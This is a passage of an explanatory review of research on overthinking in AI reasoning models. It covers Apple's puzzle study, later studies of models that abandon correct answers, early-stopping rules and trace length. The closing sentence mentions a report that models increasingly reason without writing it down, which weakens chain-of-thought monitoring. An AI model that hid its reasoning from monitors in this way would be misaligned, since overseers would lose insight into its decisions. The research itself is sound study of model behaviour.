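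The revision also discusses why Claude can make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fails River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in training data. They add that a puzzle's formal complexity is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, and that they use complexity mainly to track behaviour within each puzzle. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to treat easy, medium and hard as the same categories across all four puzzles.

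### Shorter traces near the collapse

The researchers also found something close to the opposite of overthinking. Reasoning models at first write longer traces as puzzles grow, but near the size at which their accuracy collapses, the traces start to get shorter, even though the models are mostly well below their token limits. The effect is strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In June the researchers called it a "consistent pattern across all three" of the models they plotted, and in July "a common pattern across most experiments".

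Shojaee and colleagues interpret the decline as a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale. Khan and colleagues compare it to a person sensibly giving up on a task they see is beyond them, and suggest that models may have learned something similar in training. Lawsen thinks that models may misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon. We can't distinguish between these explanations from trace length alone, because all three predict a decline.

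The decline is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude fixates on an early wrong answer and wastes its remaining token budget. If the budget is the 64,000 tokens the researchers allowed, a model that stops early leaves much of it unused. The claim makes more sense if it refers only to the tokens Claude wrote after the wrong answer. The Decoder describes the failure on the hardest puzzles as "underthinking", which fits the shorter traces better. Lawrence Chan's rerun of the Tower of Hanoi experiment, in which Claude did not try to work through the moves for nine or more disks, also fits them better.

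## Late 2025 and 2026: studies of models that think past the answer

Shojaee and colleagues did not report how often Claude reached a correct solution and then gave a wrong answer. Later studies came closer to measuring this, mostly on mathematics and with open models, whose traces researchers can cut short or edit. The studies consistently found that models often keep reasoning when they could already have answered, but their results differ on how often the extra reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

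### Models given the correct solution

Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested whether models would accept a correct solution placed in their own traces. They ran three models on the 2024 AIME: a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the much smaller DeepScaleR, trained with reinforcement learning. Each model first attempted a problem normally. The researchers then cut its trace at every "Wait" or "Alternatively", inserted the full correct solution as if the model had just thought of it, and let it continue.

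The researchers counted everything after the inserted solution as overthinking. The models often went on at length, doubted the solution, and in some cases ended on a different answer. On one especially hard problem, no model confidently reached the right answer even after receiving it. One model took about 3,000 tokens to accept an inserted answer, writing that it did so "given the time I have". The researchers saw only two cases in which a model consistently took up the solution from some point in its trace onward and finished quickly.

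They give examples of wrong endings but no overall rate. An inserted solution also differs from one the model has worked out, and a model that cannot follow the argument for it has some reason to doubt it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about easy puzzles. It is more relevant to hard ones, where Claude's traces contained no correct solution, because it suggests that a model might not recognise a correct solution even if one appeared.

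### Repeated checking and needless exploration

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) tested how much thinking contributes by turning it off in 14 open models on six sets of mostly simple questions. The paper initially defined overthinking as extra tokens that bring no gain in performance. It reported that on simple questions, thinking made responses five to twenty times longer with "no substantial gains". For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, that description fits first-grade word problems, where accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, but not GSM8K, where it rose from 74.8% to 91.5%.

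The researchers also made questions about dates progressively harder. These are the results for Qwen3-235B:

| Level | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Words without thinking | Words with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.6% | 114 | 680 |
| 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| 4 | 14.6% | 47.8% | 335 | 2,844 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

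Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking is valuable only in a "narrow middle ground", which resembles the middle of Apple's three regimes. Results at the first two levels support Apple's finding for easy puzzles. Results at the hardest levels do not match its finding for hard puzzles, because thinking helps most at level 5, by about 37 points, and accuracy flattens out near 45% instead of falling to zero. Harder questions might still produce a collapse.

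To see what the extra text contained, the researchers built a tool called TRACE and applied it to four of the larger models. TRACE uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to split each trace into steps that contain an answer and to label each step as, for example, a check, a correction or a return to an earlier path. It keeps repeated answers, which Apple's duplicate filter removed, so it can distinguish rechecking from exploration.

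Two patterns emerged in traces with at least three different answers. In the first, called Explorer and typical of Qwen3-235B, the correct answer could appear at any stage, and the model often went on to consider alternatives and sometimes discarded the right answer. In the second, called Late Landing, the other three models worked through wrong answers, reached the right one near the end, and then verified it repeatedly.

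Explorer resembles Apple's account of easy puzzles. Late Landing resembles its account of medium ones, with rechecking like that in the printed Tower of Hanoi trace added at the end. But Zhang and colleagues found that the pattern generally depended on the model, not the question. If they are right, an analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone is a weak basis for claims about reasoning models in general.

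*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to Apple's position analysis. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that gave an answer, including repeats, and human checkers agreed with about 94% of a sample of 426. The researchers call the text between one answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and generally fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

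The results for an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 show how the timing changed with difficulty.

| | MATH500 (easier) | AIME 2024 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the first answer | 2,241 | 9,232 |
| Tokens after the first answer | 2,194 | 3,450 |
| Accuracy of the first answer | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy of the final answer | 98.4% | 90.0% |

The first answer comes about halfway through the reasoning on MATH500, the easier set, and nearly three-quarters of the way through on AIME 2024, the harder one. All eight models show this shift, which supports Apple's finding that solutions come early on easy problems and later on medium ones. All eight also wrote more tokens after the first answer on AIME 2024, even though this reflection was a smaller share of the reasoning than on MATH500.

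The content of these models' traces matches Apple's findings less closely. Apple's researchers describe Claude moving on to incorrect solutions after solving an easy puzzle, whereas these models mostly confirmed the answer they already had. On medium puzzles, Claude went through incorrect solutions before finding a correct one, but on harder mathematics problems these models took longer to propose any answer and usually kept the first one. Some of this difference may come from the tasks. Apple's researchers told Claude to write out a full list of moves for every potential solution, while a model working on a mathematics problem often has no answer to write down until it reaches the end.

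Kang and colleagues also found that the repetition can help in training. They trained two ordinary models on traces that stopped at either the first or the sixth answer, keeping the total amount of training text equal. The longer traces raised accuracy by about four points on average, almost entirely by improving the models' first answers. Repeated checks may therefore be useful in training data even if they add little when the model answers a question.

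### The least reasoning a question needs

A model may be able to answer correctly well before it writes an answer down. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest point at which a model could do so. They split a model's complete trace into steps at the line breaks. They then cut the trace off at each step, including before the first, and added a sentence in which the model announces that it suddenly has the answer, which forced it to give one. The shortest portion of the trace that produces a correct answer is the least reasoning that model needs for the question.

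Any reasoning after this point is overthinking. It is verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if the final answer is wrong, which corresponds to Kaya's distinction between wasteful and destructive overthinking. The harmful rate is

H = (questions right at some point but wrong at the end) / (all questions)

This equals the accuracy the model would have if it always stopped at its first correct answer, minus its actual accuracy. Nobody could use that stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

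The researchers used six benchmarks to test five models that reason about images. These models could often answer correctly without written reasoning. Harmful rates ranged from 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on a set of diagram questions to 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision, a harder mathematics benchmark. Two text-only models had high harmful rates on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the 2025 AIME.

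| Model and test | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full trace | Accuracy with perfect stopping | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

With perfect stopping, Qwen3 would have needed about 30 steps per AIME problem on average. Its actual traces had about 373.

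These rates probably overstate how often a model solves a problem and then loses the solution, because a single correct answer among hundreds of forced ones is enough to count. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that wavers between the options may pick the right one without solving the problem. Caldarella and colleagues point out that on the image benchmarks, harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to supply its own answer (24%) than when it chose from a list (11%), the opposite of what we would expect from guessing. This is a reasonable reply, although the two groups contain different questions. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the AIME results, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Even so, an answer that appears once when the model is forced to respond may be one it had not yet derived or checked.

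Kang and colleagues got a very different result on the same competition, AIME 2025, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 67.9% at its first written answer to 70.8% at the end. The two results are compatible because Kang and colleagues counted answers the model wrote without being interrupted, while the other study counted answers it gave when interrupted. Apple's researchers also counted uninterrupted solutions, so Kang's result is the better guide to how often models abandon them. This seems to be uncommon, at least in mathematics.

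Caldarella and colleagues also found that after the first correct answer, the chance that the model would still answer correctly fell quickly, to about 20% after roughly 100 more steps. Only unusually long traces continue for that many steps, and they probably come mostly from questions that are difficult for the model, so the figure doesn't describe a typical trace.

Another language model classified the errors in 4,842 harmful traces from the image benchmarks. Arithmetic was not the main cause for any combination of model and benchmark; misread images and faulty logic were much more common. One model was asked which population would decrease if gulls disappeared. It correctly answered krill but later changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation.

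The early correct answers support Apple's finding on easy puzzles. The harmful cases go beyond that finding, because Apple's researchers claimed only that models wasted computation on easy puzzles, and Caldarella and colleagues found the largest losses on harder benchmarks. Caldarella and colleagues' method would be difficult to apply to Apple's hard puzzles. An interrupted model would have to write out hundreds of moves as its answer, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

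### Whether shorter traces help

Stopping models sooner might keep them from losing right answers, but it lowered overall accuracy when Caldarella and colleagues tried it. Their rule stops the model once its forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. Requiring five steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Requiring only two cut the trace to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2%. A wrong answer can be as stable as a right one, so the rule presumably stopped some traces before the model would have corrected itself.

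The reported harmful rate also rose, from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and 14.1% with the two-step rule. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, under which accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions the model got right at any point. Cutting a trace short cannot increase that share, yet the sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7% with the five-step rule. The comparison may have used new traces or a different counting method. The loss of accuracy is therefore a more reliable result than the rise in the harmful rate.

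Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first written answer, which saved about 30% of its tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. When they let it continue to a third answer on questions that a small classifier flagged as likely to benefit, they saved 24.5% of tokens and accuracy was 81.8%. Accuracy fell more than it did when Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to stop at its first correct solution, but a rule that works without an answer key also stops at wrong answers.

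Early stopping can help some models and hurt others. On the level 3 date questions, Zhang and colleagues stopped models after two consecutive checks of the same answer, which roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 62.2% for Qwen3-235B, which tended to explore, but fell from 83.8% to 68.9% for Qwen3-32B, which tended to verify. Allowing Qwen3-32B a third check brought its accuracy back to 80.2%, so checks that might look redundant were preventing errors in that model. Apple's researchers treat everything after the first correct solution as waste, and this result weakens the case for doing so.

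### Trace length and difficulty

Apple's researchers also treated the length of a trace as a measure of effort and expected it to grow with the puzzle's difficulty. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has questioned this assumption. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, finds the shortest path. The number of operations A* needs is an exact measure of a maze's difficulty, and a model that had learned the algorithm properly would write a trace of matching length.

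The model solved 80% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, and the length of its traces broadly followed the difficulty of these mazes. It solved only 5 out of 100 grids with no walls, which are trivial for A*, and on some of them it kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, reports a rank correlation between trace length and difficulty of 0.98 where the two matched well, and 0.02 on unfamiliar problems. The group concludes that trace length depends more on how far a problem is from the training data than on how much computation the problem needs.

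This offers another possible reason for long traces on easy puzzles, but it does not fit Apple's examples very well. The two-disk Tower of Hanoi is a textbook puzzle that Claude had almost certainly seen in training. Unlike Claude, the maze model learned only to imitate one algorithm and had no reinforcement learning. On most of the empty grids it never found a solution, so its long traces there are not overthinking in the sense of reasoning past a solution.

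The wider evidence is mixed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Apple and maze results alongside work by Yang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models encode a problem's complexity in their early layers and adjust how much they reflect. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, cites cognitive scientists who have compared trace length with the effort people need to solve a problem, as well as others who dispute the comparison. A long trace in Apple's results is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a puzzle was hard for the model.

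### Newer models

These experiments cover mathematics, dates, science questions, images and mazes, but none repeats the position analysis on Apple's four puzzles. Nearly all the models tested are open models that were weaker than the best systems of their time. The experiments therefore can't show whether a stronger model would find the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solution that Claude's traces lacked, or how much it would write after finding it.

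Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and much stronger models have followed. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open math problem in one attempt. Success in mathematics does not guarantee that a model can write out hundreds of moves without a mistake. But Apple's finding that correct solutions never appeared on hard puzzles comes from tests of one early reasoning model, without tools and at particular puzzle sizes, so it does not establish a limit on reasoning models in 2026.

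Repeating the analysis today might also reveal less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that improvements in pretraining make models better at reasoning without writing it down. A model may therefore reach a solution well before it appears in the trace.
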